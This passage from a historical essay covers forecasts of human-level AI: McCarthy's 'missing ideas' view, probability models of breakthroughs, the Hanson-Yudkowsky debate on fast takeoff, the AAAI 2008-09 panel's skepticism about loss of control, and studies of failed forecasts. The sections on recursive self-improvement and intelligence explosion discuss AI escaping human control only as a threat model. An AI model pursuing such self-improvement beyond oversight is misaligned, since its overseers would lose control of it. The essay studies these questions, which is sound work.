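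McCarthy thought some dates in the range were more likely than others. In Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), *The Singularity*, which contains their separate replies to an essay by Kurzweil, he doubted that human-level AI would take as long as 500 years. At AI@50, according to Moor, he called human-level AI by 2056 likely but not assured. He was much more optimistic than most people there. In a vote at the meeting, only 23 of 123 people chose fifty years or less. The vote had no option for people who thought the date unknowable, so voters who agreed with McCarthy about that still had to pick a period.

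McCarthy did not contradict himself by calling the date unpredictable and 2056 likely. Nobody can predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but physicists can say how likely it is to decay within an hour. They can do so because they have observed a great many atoms, whereas human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once, so McCarthy's "likely" was a judgement with no such record behind it.

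### Why McCarthy rejected extrapolation

Kurzweil's method was to extend trends. McCarthy said in his 2004 lecture that AI had nothing like Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. He also said that more of the same would not produce human-level AI, and gave as examples computers a thousand times faster, more facts in Cyc (a large database of common-sense knowledge) and bigger neural networks. His judgement about neural networks looks worse now, because much of AI's later progress came from making them bigger.

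McCarthy also denied that progress in general was speeding up. In his reply to Kurzweil he argued that inventions had changed people's lives faster in the nineteenth century than in the twentieth. In 1815 armies fought the battle of New Orleans because news of a peace treaty signed in Europe had not reached them. By 1870 a telegraph cable crossed the Atlantic. He thought a person would find a month without nineteenth-century inventions much harder than a month without twentieth-century ones. Aaronson later made a similar complaint about the years after 1950, but McCarthy concluded only that the curves gave no information about how far away AI was, not that it was far away.

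McCarthy compared AI to genetics in *Dartmouth and Beyond*, a set of slides on the 1956 project and its aftermath. Biologists deciphered the genetic code a hundred years after Mendel's work on heredity. A biologist of Mendel's time could not have predicted that interval from the progress of plant breeding, because nobody yet knew what a gene was made of.

In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) claimed that most AI researchers shared his view that general intelligence required new fundamental ideas, and that its date was therefore unpredictable. He wrote that a few thought they could reach it by writing large numbers of programs of the current kind and assembling vast stores of facts. He cited no survey for this, and none of the surveys of 2005–2009 directly measured how many researchers held each view. Many of the AGI researchers at AGI-09 also thought that progress depended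 on theoretical breakthroughs but still gave dates, so researchers could believe new ideas were needed without believing the date was unpredictable.

### The missing ideas

McCarthy had a rule for detecting a missing idea. If people do a task better than computers, or computers need an enormous amount of calculation to match them, the programmers do not understand the mental mechanism the task requires. By this rule chess programs were a weak achievement, because they made up for a lack of understanding by doing millions of times as much calculation as a person.

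McCarthy called the failure of Go programs a "scandalous weakness". He suspected that they lacked the way people divide a position into parts, analyse each part and then work out how the parts affect one another. Nine months later, MoGo beat a professional in a handicap game by simulating partly random games, not by the mechanism McCarthy had described. He could have replied that MoGo still lacked understanding, since it needed 800 processors to play like a strong amateur. Even so, the case suggests that an expert can correctly recognise that an idea is missing but misidentify it.

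He named several other gaps, all from his own logic-based approach to AI. One was a general method of nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. When people hear about a bird, they assume that it can fly, and they drop the assumption when they hear that it is a penguin. Ordinary logic does not allow this, because in ordinary logic a new fact never removes a conclusion. McCarthy's partial solution, called circumscription, has the program assume that as few things are abnormal as the facts permit. The programmer states that things normally do not fly, that birds are an exception, and that penguins are an exception among birds. The program can then conclude that

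$$\text{flies}(x) \leftrightarrow \text{bird}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{penguin}(x),$$

or that the things that fly are the birds that are not penguins. This works for birds, but McCarthy conjectured that such simple theories would not be enough for common sense in general.

A second gap concerned things without exact boundaries. Nobody can say exactly which rocks belong to Mount Everest, but whether the climbers Mallory and Irvine reached its summit in 1924 still has a definite answer. A machine has to reason from inexactly defined ideas to such answers. A third gap was self-awareness. A person asked whether the president is now sitting or standing knows at once that he does not know and that thinking harder will not help. McCarthy asked how a robot should know this.

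He illustrated the difficulty of common sense with the old puzzle of finding a building's height with a barometer. The textbook answer compares the air pressure at the top and the bottom. A person could also drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, lower it on a string and measure the string, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for the answer. A programmer cannot list in advance every fact that might be useful, because there are endlessly many.

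McCarthy expected that there were further problems nobody had identified, but he allowed that some of them might "turn out to be automatic consequences" of a general method. He mentioned this only in passing, though it matters a great deal for the date. The wait is probably long if each problem needs its own breakthrough, but it could be short if one discovery solves most of them, even though the list of problems would look just as discouraging the day before that discovery.

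### Minsky's complaint and McCarthy's fellowships

When the organisers of AI@50 asked what AI would be like in fifty years, Minsky complained that too few bright students pursued their own ideas. Muehlhauser found that Minsky had quoted a version of McCarthy's range, "four to 400 years", as early as 1981, so the two had probably long agreed on how uncertain the date was.

The same complaint led McCarthy to propose fellowships that would each support one graduate student or new researcher for five years. He thought human-level AI was more likely to come from individuals than from research programmes recommended by committees. The fellows could move between institutions and would not normally have to write progress reports. The possible sponsors he named were two US government agencies and the field's scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI),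 which had $7 million left. At $70,000 a year each, that would have supported twenty fellows for the full five years.

McCarthy's fellowships would have cost far less than the $100 billion a year in the AGI-09 survey question, but the plan fits the view of many respondents that money would not create more people with the right ideas. It would have funded the researchers themselves. Nobody could know in advance whether twenty independent researchers would find anything, and they might all have spent five years on wrong ideas. Minsky would presumably have wanted them to publish those ideas too.

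### How the chance depends on the number of missing ideas

McCarthy's "five years or 500" does not specify how much probability to assign to the next ten years. A simple calculation, which McCarthy did not make, illustrates what that probability depends on.

Suppose that exactly one idea is missing, that someone is equally likely to find it in any year, and that the chance of finding it within 50 years is 50 per cent. The chance of finding it within $t$ years is then

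$$P(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/50}.$$

This gives a probability of about 13 per cent over ten years. Someone who held this view in 2006 should therefore have thought human-level AI by 2016 unlikely, but still a real possibility.

Now suppose that five ideas are missing, and that people can look for each one only after they have found the one before. Each takes a random time at the same average rate of $\lambda$ ideas a year. The chance that all $n$ ideas have arrived within $t$ years is

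$$P_n(t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^k}{k!}.$$

If five ideas are needed and the chance of finding them all within 50 years is still 50 per cent, $\lambda$ must be about 0.093, or one idea every 10.7 years on average. At that rate, the average number found in ten years is slightly less than one, and the chance of finding all five in that time is about 0.3 per cent.

| Missing ideas | Chance within 10 years | Within 50 years | Still waiting after 100 years |
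|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 50% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 50% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 50% | 4% |

Two people could therefore agree that the chance of success by 2056 was 50 per cent and still give chances for the next decade that differed by a factor of nearly fifty. The order in which the ideas are discovered matters much less than how many are needed. If researchers could look for all five ideas at once, and the chance over 50 years stayed at 50 per cent, the ten-year chance would rise only to about 0.4 per cent.

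Nobody in 2006 knew how many ideas were missing, and it was unclear how to count them. A person who thought one and five equally likely should have averaged the two results and put the chance for the next ten years at between 6 and 7 per cent. Almost all of that chance comes from the possibility that only one idea was missing. Dismissing a sudden breakthrough therefore required being nearly certain that several ideas were missing, rather than just having a good argument that they probably were.

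The last column is also relevant to McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years. The more steps there are, the more their random delays average out and the more predictable the total time becomes, so a range that wide fits one or two missing ideas better than a long list. Aaronson's "million little keys" would lead to a fairly predictable date if anyone knew how fast people found keys, so his uncertainty has to come from not knowing that rate.

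McCarthy did not know the rate either, which affects whether he should have kept the same range for thirty years. If the yearly chance of a breakthrough is known and constant, the forecast for the years ahead should stay the same however long the wait. If the rate is unknown, each decade without a breakthrough is some evidence that breakthroughs are rare, so the estimated date should move later. It should move earlier if people have found some of the ideas in the meantime. McCarthy saw enormous advances in AI over those years, but he wrote in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (October 2006) that the field still had no well accepted, plausible plan for reaching human-level AI.

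The same calculation can include Minsky's complaint if we suppose that more independent researchers would double the rate of discovery. The date by which the odds are even then moves from 50 years away to 25, however many ideas are missing. The chance of success within ten years rises from 13 to 24 per cent if one idea is missing, and from 0.3 to about 4 per cent if five are.

### Turning remarks into probabilities

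The Uncertain Future, a web tool from about 2009, let visitors build their own forecasts of this kind. They first chose a probability distribution for the date when people would create AI by copying the brain in detail. They then chose another for human-level AI of any other design, assuming no great disruption occurred. To help with the second choice, the page offered remarks by Hofstadter, McCarthy, Moravec, Bostrom and others, with buttons that loaded the designers' interpretation of each remark as a curve.

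The designers took Hofstadter's comment about "a very very long ways to go" to mean that human-level AI was unlikely within 60 years. They took McCarthy's range to justify a wide curve, but not too wide, so they gave it twice the spread of Hofstadter's and centred it later. This is a poor reading of the two men, since McCarthy had called human-level AI likely by 2056 and Hofstadter hoped not to live to see it. The designers had worked from a 2002 remark in which McCarthy mentioned 500 years but gave no central estimate.

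The tool improved on a list of quotations in one respect, because visitors had to say how likely each period was. But a curve looks like something the expert measured, even when the designers inferred it from a sentence or two.

### A breakthrough and a takeoff are different events

A sudden breakthrough is a discovery that brings human-level AI within reach much sooner than expected from the visible state of research. A fast takeoff is a rapid rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People at the time often discussed both under the name "singularity", but either could happen without the other. A lone researcher might find the missing idea in 2010 and build a machine that then improved only gradually. Or the field might take until 2150 to reach human level by small steps, and machines might then far surpass people within a month.

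The argument for a fast takeoff dates back to at least 1959. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote that year that people could have a good enough machine design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The better machine would design a better one still, and so on.

If a machine well below human level could improve itself, human-level AI would arrive sooner than it would through human research alone. In 2007, McCarthy thought that an AI system might one day raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI, but that no system had yet reached the level at which this process could begin. He also expected that someone would eventually build a working "child machine" that learned from experience and from books, but he thought the programs of the day did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading.

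### Hanson and Yudkowsky on self-improvement

In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of blog posts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects these posts as a book. "Foom" is slang for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. They mainly disagreed about whether one small project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world, but much of the dispute depended on how many ideas an advance needs, which also affects how likely a sudden breakthrough is.

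Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose staff make tools that help to make better tools. They keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. He granted that such loops exist and contribute to economic growth. But most run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

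His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who understood in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team that worked on this plan for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. He had the right vision decades early, and his tools were about as good a candidate for improving one another as anyone has found. Yet they did not make his team radically productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

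Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a few key insights, and doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have helped him much. Useful tools, he thought, also need thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users gradually accumulates. If AI is like this, no single discovery will suddenly produce it, and no small team will get far ahead of everyone else.

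Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was the wrong kind. He paid most attention to cumulative advantage, where earlier gains make later gains easier, and to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its own input. He thought these factors explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. Engelbart's engineers got better tools but kept the same brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be improving the thing doing the designing. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

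A geometric series shows what is at stake, although neither man put it this way in these exchanges. Suppose that a first improvement of size $g$ makes possible a second one $r$ times as large, which makes possible a third one $r$ times as large again. If $r$ is less than 1, the total gain is

$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}.$$

With $r = \tfrac{1}{2}$, an initial 10 per cent improvement grows to a total of 20 per cent and then stops. If $r$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Engelbart's case suggests that $r$ was well below 1 for a small team of people with computers. Yudkowsky's argument gives a reason to expect a higher $r$ for a machine that redesigns itself, but no reason to expect it to exceed 1, and no machine in 2008 could provide evidence that it would.

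Hanson also listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the others. One was "lumpy design", where quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Another was leaked information, which lets competitors copy the leader. He thought that farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier great innovations mainly because information about them leaked more easily, and he expected this to continue. Yudkowsky accepted these factors and added others, but the two disagreed about how AI would score on them. Hanson's history of tools supports the view that many small choices matter more, but people operate those tools, and a method of learning might depend much more on a few crucial choices than an office full of software does.

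Hanson asked what odds would have been reasonable for Engelbart's team to take over the world. A figure would have helped, but neither man gave one in the opening posts. Hanson wrote that with such enormous potential gains, even a very tiny probability might attract an investor, so the practical difference between a chance of one in ten and one in a thousand might have been smaller than it appears from their argument.

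Yudkowsky (2006) opened the draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), his chapter in a book on global catastrophes, with the warning that the greatest danger of AI, by far, is that people conclude too early that they understand it. This is a good argument against confident forecasts that AI is far away, and he used a similar one against Aaronson. It is an equally good argument against confident claims about what a self-improving machine would do.

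### Hall and the bootstrap fallacy

J. Storrs Hall, who worked on nanotechnology and AI, noted in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth project had proposed self-improvement as a topic, and that every attempt in the following half century to build a machine that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed. The idea that someone could build one had come to be called the "bootstrap fallacy". Optimists maintained that such a machine was possible and would produce a powerful feedback loop.

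Fifty years of failure are some evidence against an easy method, but they do not weaken Good's argument. He claimed only that a sufficiently capable program could improve itself, and no program of those fifty years came close to an engineer's ability to design programs.

Hall made a more specific objection to stories in which an AI far surpasses people overnight. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) quotes him as calling many of these stories "circular", because they seem to assume "hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point". To rapidly improve every area of its own design, the machine would already have to be better than the human experts in all of them.

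Hall's objection works well against an early takeoff. A program with the ability of an average student would add one average student to a field of thousands of researchers and hardly speed it up. The objection works less well once machines match good researchers, because people can copy a program. A thousand copies of a competent researcher, all working day and night, might speed up the field a great deal even if none were superhuman. The objection therefore separates the arrival of human-level AI from a later takeoff more cleanly than the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky did. If self-improvement only becomes powerful at about the human level, it can speed up progress after human-level AI arrives but does little to bring that arrival forward.

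### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

Mainstream AI researchers gave their own view soon afterwards. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of AAAI, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Thrun, whose team had built Stanley, and Andrew Ng, later a prominent figure in deep learning. After months of discussion by email and telephone, the participants met at Asilomar, California, at the end of February 2009.

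AAAI's published instructions to the panel covered the "nature and timing" of possible successes in AI, and the prospect that machines would match or surpass people. But the interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, gives no date for human-level AI and states no probabilities. It records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. One of the panel's three groups recommended that AI scientists tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and explain why they felt comfortable.

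The report does not give that explanation, which is its main weakness as evidence. Some panellists also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, which they said would improve understanding of how likely one was. That was sensible advice, but it is difficult to be confident that an intelligence explosion is improbable while still working out what would count as one.

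Molecular biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 because they had recently learned to modify genetic material and urgently needed to decide what was safe. In their report, Horvitz and Selman saw no such emergency in AI, which had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". They added that AI scientists openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. Some panellists thought the sense of urgency came from people outside the field, and the report mentions Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film based on it.

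Slow progress is weaker evidence against a sudden breakthrough than the panel seems to have thought. In the one-idea case above, the years before the discovery look much like any other years, and the chance of the discovery coming within the next ten years stays at 13 per cent. One would expect steady progress if AI advances by thousands of small insights, as Hanson argued, but also if researchers are improving narrow programs while a crucial idea is still missing.

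The panel asked for research on ways to verify the behaviour of complex systems. According to Horvitz (2014), *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, it also led to a century-long project to study AI's effects.

In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had thought developments in AI needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist and perhaps overhyped. Five years later, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress appeared to be accelerating dramatically. The main reason he gave was that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)".

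## Whether past overoptimism justified caution

Several founders of AI had predicted dates for human-level AI that had already passed, which gave researchers in the mid-2000s another reason to distrust any such date. A cautious listener could argue that AI forecasters had always been too optimistic, and that Kurzweil's and Goertzel's dates should be trusted less because they were the same kind of forecast.

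How to discount a forecast depends on what was wrong with the old ones. If forecasters are biased towards early dates, a listener who hears "2030" should expect a later date, such as 2050 or 2080. If they are ignorant, the listener should consider a wide range of years that still includes 2030. The founders were clearly too optimistic, but it is harder to show that their whole field was, or that the forecasters of 2006 still had the same bias.

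### What the founders predicted

The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made the best-known early forecasts. Simon presented them in a talk to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). He predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

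Simon had some evidence for his optimism. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints his list of what computers could already do, which included finding proofs of theorems, designing small electric motors and playing "a pretty fair game of checkers". He warned that such programs were still very few, but he expected machines to handle the full range of problems to which people had applied their minds within a "visible future". He gave no date for that, but he predicted that chess would take ten years, and it took forty.

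The mathematician Richard Bellman objected in the same journal a few months later. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* begins with mock advice for would-be prophets: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell summarised his view of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" in *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958). So critics were warning about overoptimism in AI before any forecast could have proved wrong.

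In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser, who tracked down many of these forecasts in their original context, doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. This is weak evidence, because even a party that is worse at everything has a comparative advantage in something. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time on law. Simon could therefore have meant his sentence literally and still have expected people to operate earth-moving equipment.

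The mathematician I. J. Good revised his forecast dates several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until between 1972 and 1989, provided that it came within a century at all. In 1962 he chose 1978. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, after which reaching a human baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity, in the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved sixteen years later in the eight years since 1962.

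Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". By 1967 he was convinced that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this to happen by the 1990s.

The most extreme forecast of the period may not be genuine. In a 1970 Life magazine article about a Stanford robot called Shakey, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it and later called the quotation "made up". The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and described the robot hurrying from office to office, although Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, said that the team never demonstrated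 anything for him.

These are good reasons to ignore the quotation, but not to accept everything Minsky said about it afterwards. He recalled that he had already shared McCarthy's uncertainty about the date, but this fits badly with what he had published in 1967. Even without the Life article, the founders' predictions were too optimistic.

### What the rest of the field thought

The founders did not persuade everyone. In a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could do if someone programmed it properly. Pierce answered that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?"

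Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and took part in the 1956 Dartmouth project, suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described function. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent. In 1963 he said that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the methods of the day at length in 1965. Muehlhauser had expected the attack to be poor, but he judged it largely correct and for roughly the right reasons.

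Most early AI publications did not predict when general intelligence would arrive. Researchers who expected slow progress had little motive to publish a forecast, so the surviving forecasts probably overstate how optimistic the field was. Polls help correct for this because they include people who would not have volunteered a date.

The only known poll of the period dates from 1972. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, reported it in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In the poll, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how long it would take to build a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". About 27 per cent expected it within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years and 42 per cent later than that. Michie treated these answers as subjective opinion and said that nobody yet had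 an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress.

The median answer was fifty years, or 2022. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, only two of the ten later surveys with a median had one farther away. But the survey seems to have offered no answer between 20 and 50 years, so people who expected to wait 35 years may have rounded up, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out.

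Even so, Michie's 1972 poll weakens the case for discounting new forecasts because old ones failed. The optimistic quarter of his respondents had been proved wrong by 1992, but the median forecast was 2022, so the typical forecast had not failed by 2006. The failed forecasts came from a few famous people and a minority of their colleagues.

### Whether the field had become gloomier by 2006

About 59 per cent of those who answered Michie's question expected success within fifty years. At AI@50, 23 of 123 voters (19 per cent) did. At first sight, three decades of disappointment had reduced the share of optimists by about two thirds.

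Much of this difference could come from the questions. Michie's wording describes how well a machine performs, so it avoids the trouble that "every aspect" caused at AI@50. The published 1972 results also have no "never" category, so a respondent who thought human-level AI impossible had to choose "more than 50 years" or leave the question blank. Four of the 67 respondents apparently left it blank.

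Excluding the "never" votes, 23 of the remaining 73 people at AI@50, or 32 per cent, chose fifty years or less, still well below the earlier poll's 59 per cent. For AI@50 to match that poll, milder wording would have had to change the answers of half of the hundred people who said "later" or "never". That is a large shift but not an absurd one, since 46 per cent chose fifty years or less in the vote on understanding the brain's architecture. That question concerned knowledge rather than a finished machine, but it avoided the phrase "every aspect".

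The two groups also differed in makeup, since Michie's respondents all worked in or near machine intelligence and the AI@50 voters were more mixed. Researchers had probably become more pessimistic between 1972 and 2006, but nobody can say by how much.

### The two winters

An AI winter is a period in which funding and confidence collapse. Many histories date the first to about 1973. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973) surveyed the field for Britain's Science Research Council, which was receiving a growing number of funding applications. The government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. DARPA also cut its funding at about this time. The US government had already stopped paying for machine translation after a committee reported in 1966 that nobody had achieved it for general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it.

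The historians whom Muehlhauser consulted disagree about the dates. Nils Nilsson, a veteran researcher, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Danny Hillis remembered that MIT's AI laboratory was growing explosively in 1974, but that a few years later "the problems were looking more difficult". The historians agree, though, that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard general intelligence would be.

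Michie's article illustrates what they had learned. He compared the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon with a machine that could go down to the tobacconist and back. The trip to the Moon was easier, because a few equations described everything the computer had to deal with. On the way to the tobacconist, the stairs might be blocked or the front door locked, and no programmer could prepare for every surprise. People overlook the difficulty because they have practised such errands all their lives, but Michie wrote that research in robotics was "a swift and certain cure" for thinking them simple. The cloud of dust that held up Boss in 2007 was the same kind of surprise as the blocked stairs.

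The second wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems rather than human-level AI. Companies were buying these programs, which apply the rules a human specialist uses for one narrow task. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure customers' orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. The whole industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet the collection of dated forecasts that Muehlhauser examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992. Moravec made two and the AI scientist David Waltz made one, all by extrapolating computing power without relying on expert systems.

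Veteran researchers foresaw the second AI winter, which came in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott opened a panel of senior researchers by describing a "deep unease" among those who had been in the field for more than about four years. He urged them to discipline themselves and educate the public to prevent an "AI Winter", a term the panel introduced.

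The AI promises of the 1980s were mainly about commercial products, although people often say that both AI winters followed researchers' failed promises of thinking machines. The failure of the 1980s promises is a reason to distrust companies that sell AI, but it is only weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because researchers made so few of those at the time. That leaves one wave of failed forecasts, from 1956 to about 1973.

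### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to test forecasters with data. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature back to 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if the forecaster gave probabilities. He left the date unchanged if the prediction was for a slightly weaker or stronger kind of AI.

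Armstrong and Sotala had reason to expect forecasts of human-level AI to be poor. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when their task repeats, can be broken into parts and gives them quick feedback. A forecaster of human-level AI has almost none of these advantages, since no such machine has ever existed. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which is fairly predictable progress from labour and money, from "insight", which is not predictable. They concluded that a forecast based on computing power is sound only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is needed, and that forecasters often did not show this.

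Forecasts by supposed experts commonly differed by fifty years. Of 62 such forecasts, 21 (34 per cent) put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 by supposed non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed had much the same distribution. Experts seemed to know no more than non-experts, and both groups seemed to favour a date about twenty years away because it was near enough to be exciting without much risk of being proved wrong soon.

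Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, a popular explanation which holds that people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The data did not support it. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the published spreadsheet has no column for whether forecasters were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster reached the date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert. That label covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared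 on both sides of the comparison. Darrach, the journalist whose quotation Minsky denied, counted as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and MIRI added a warning to the paper in October 2017.

Armstrong then grouped the forecasters by occupation. About 54 per cent of AGI researchers' forecasts fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47 per cent of futurists' and 27 per cent of other AI researchers'. Other AI researchers placed 23 per cent of their forecasts more than 75 years ahead, compared with 8 per cent for AGI researchers. Forecasters did tend to favour dates about twenty years away, but the tendency was stronger among AGI researchers and futurists than among other AI researchers.

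The comparison with failed forecasts has a subtler flaw, which is that short forecasts fail sooner and so are overrepresented among the failures. The following example adds numbers to one that AI Impacts invented. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicts AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2011 six of the nine forecasts have failed: three ten-year forecasts, two twenty-year forecasts and one thirty-year forecast. If nine more people then make forecasts, the full set of eighteen can have the same distribution as the failures only if six of the new forecasts are for ten years, three are for twenty and none are for thirty. Finding the same distribution in both sets would therefore suggest that recent forecasters differed from earlier ones, not that they were repeating the same error.

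The fifteen failures are also weaker evidence than a weather forecaster's errors on fifteen different days would be, because they all follow from the single fact that nobody had built human-level AI by 2012. Any forecast that comes due before a new technology arrives must fail, even if it was made shortly before the technology arrived.

### A few circles of people

AI Impacts cleaned the data, as it describes in *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed survey results, duplicates and repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, among other entries, and added some that were missing, which left 65. Six forecasts from before 1980 do stand out, because all six predicted a wait shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of this would have been

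$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^6 = \tfrac{1}{64},$$

or 1.6 per cent. So the earliest forecasters probably were more optimistic than those who followed. Forecasts from before and after 2000, on the other hand, predict similar waits.

When forecasters keep putting general AI about thirty years away as decades pass, it looks as if they are repeating a number regardless of events. AI Impacts counts this as some, but not strong, evidence against them, since a constant yearly chance of a breakthrough would also keep the expected wait constant.

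The 65 forecasts are also not all independent. Muehlhauser found that 46 of them came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists (5), a circle of futurists from the 1990s (18), and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 (23). The futurists wrote to one another regularly and read the same arguments. Muehlhauser suspected that people from other circles, such as machine learning, would have found quite different forecasts if they had done the search. Anyone in 2006 who discounted AI forecasts because of the failures before 1971 was relying on about five predictions by a handful of colleagues.

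The data do support a modest correction for one kind of bias, which is that people with exciting views are more likely to announce them. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the surveys gave later dates in about half of the cases, with an overall difference of roughly a decade. For this reason alone, a listener in 2006 could reasonably have added ten years to a date given in a book or conference talk, without concluding that the person who gave it was bad at forecasting.

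### How the memory of failure shaped the mid-2000s

At AI@50, McCarthy said the 1956 project had not met his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". His colleagues had by then been acting on that lesson for thirty years. Nilsson wrote in 1995 that the field had turned from general problem-solving to expert programs during the 1970s, partly because general intelligence was so hard to build. Because of that turn, the AGI researchers of the 2000s needed a separate name for their work.

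Some objections to the name "artificial intelligence", though, had nothing to do with embarrassment over broken promises. Newell and Simon, the boldest forecasters of the 1950s, preferred to call their work "complex information processing", according to IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon*. In 1973 Michie thought the term "not an entirely happy one" because it drew attention to machines, while the scientific goal was a theory of intelligence wherever it occurs.

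Researchers also had practical reasons to sound cautious. In June 1972, while Lighthill was preparing his report, Michie and nine others met at Lake Como in Italy to discuss threats that machine intelligence might pose to humanity, and said it was too early to speculate about the effects of their research on society. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a historical study of the episode, argues that this claim was disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to funding. But Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, said in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration."

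There is no evidence that funding influenced the AAAI panel of 2008–09, which recommended telling the public how unlikely radical outcomes were. But the field had lost funding after making large promises, so researchers had an obvious incentive to promise less, whether human-level AI was twenty years away or two hundred. An outsider could therefore learn less from their caution than their expertise would suggest.

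### Whether the field had overcorrected

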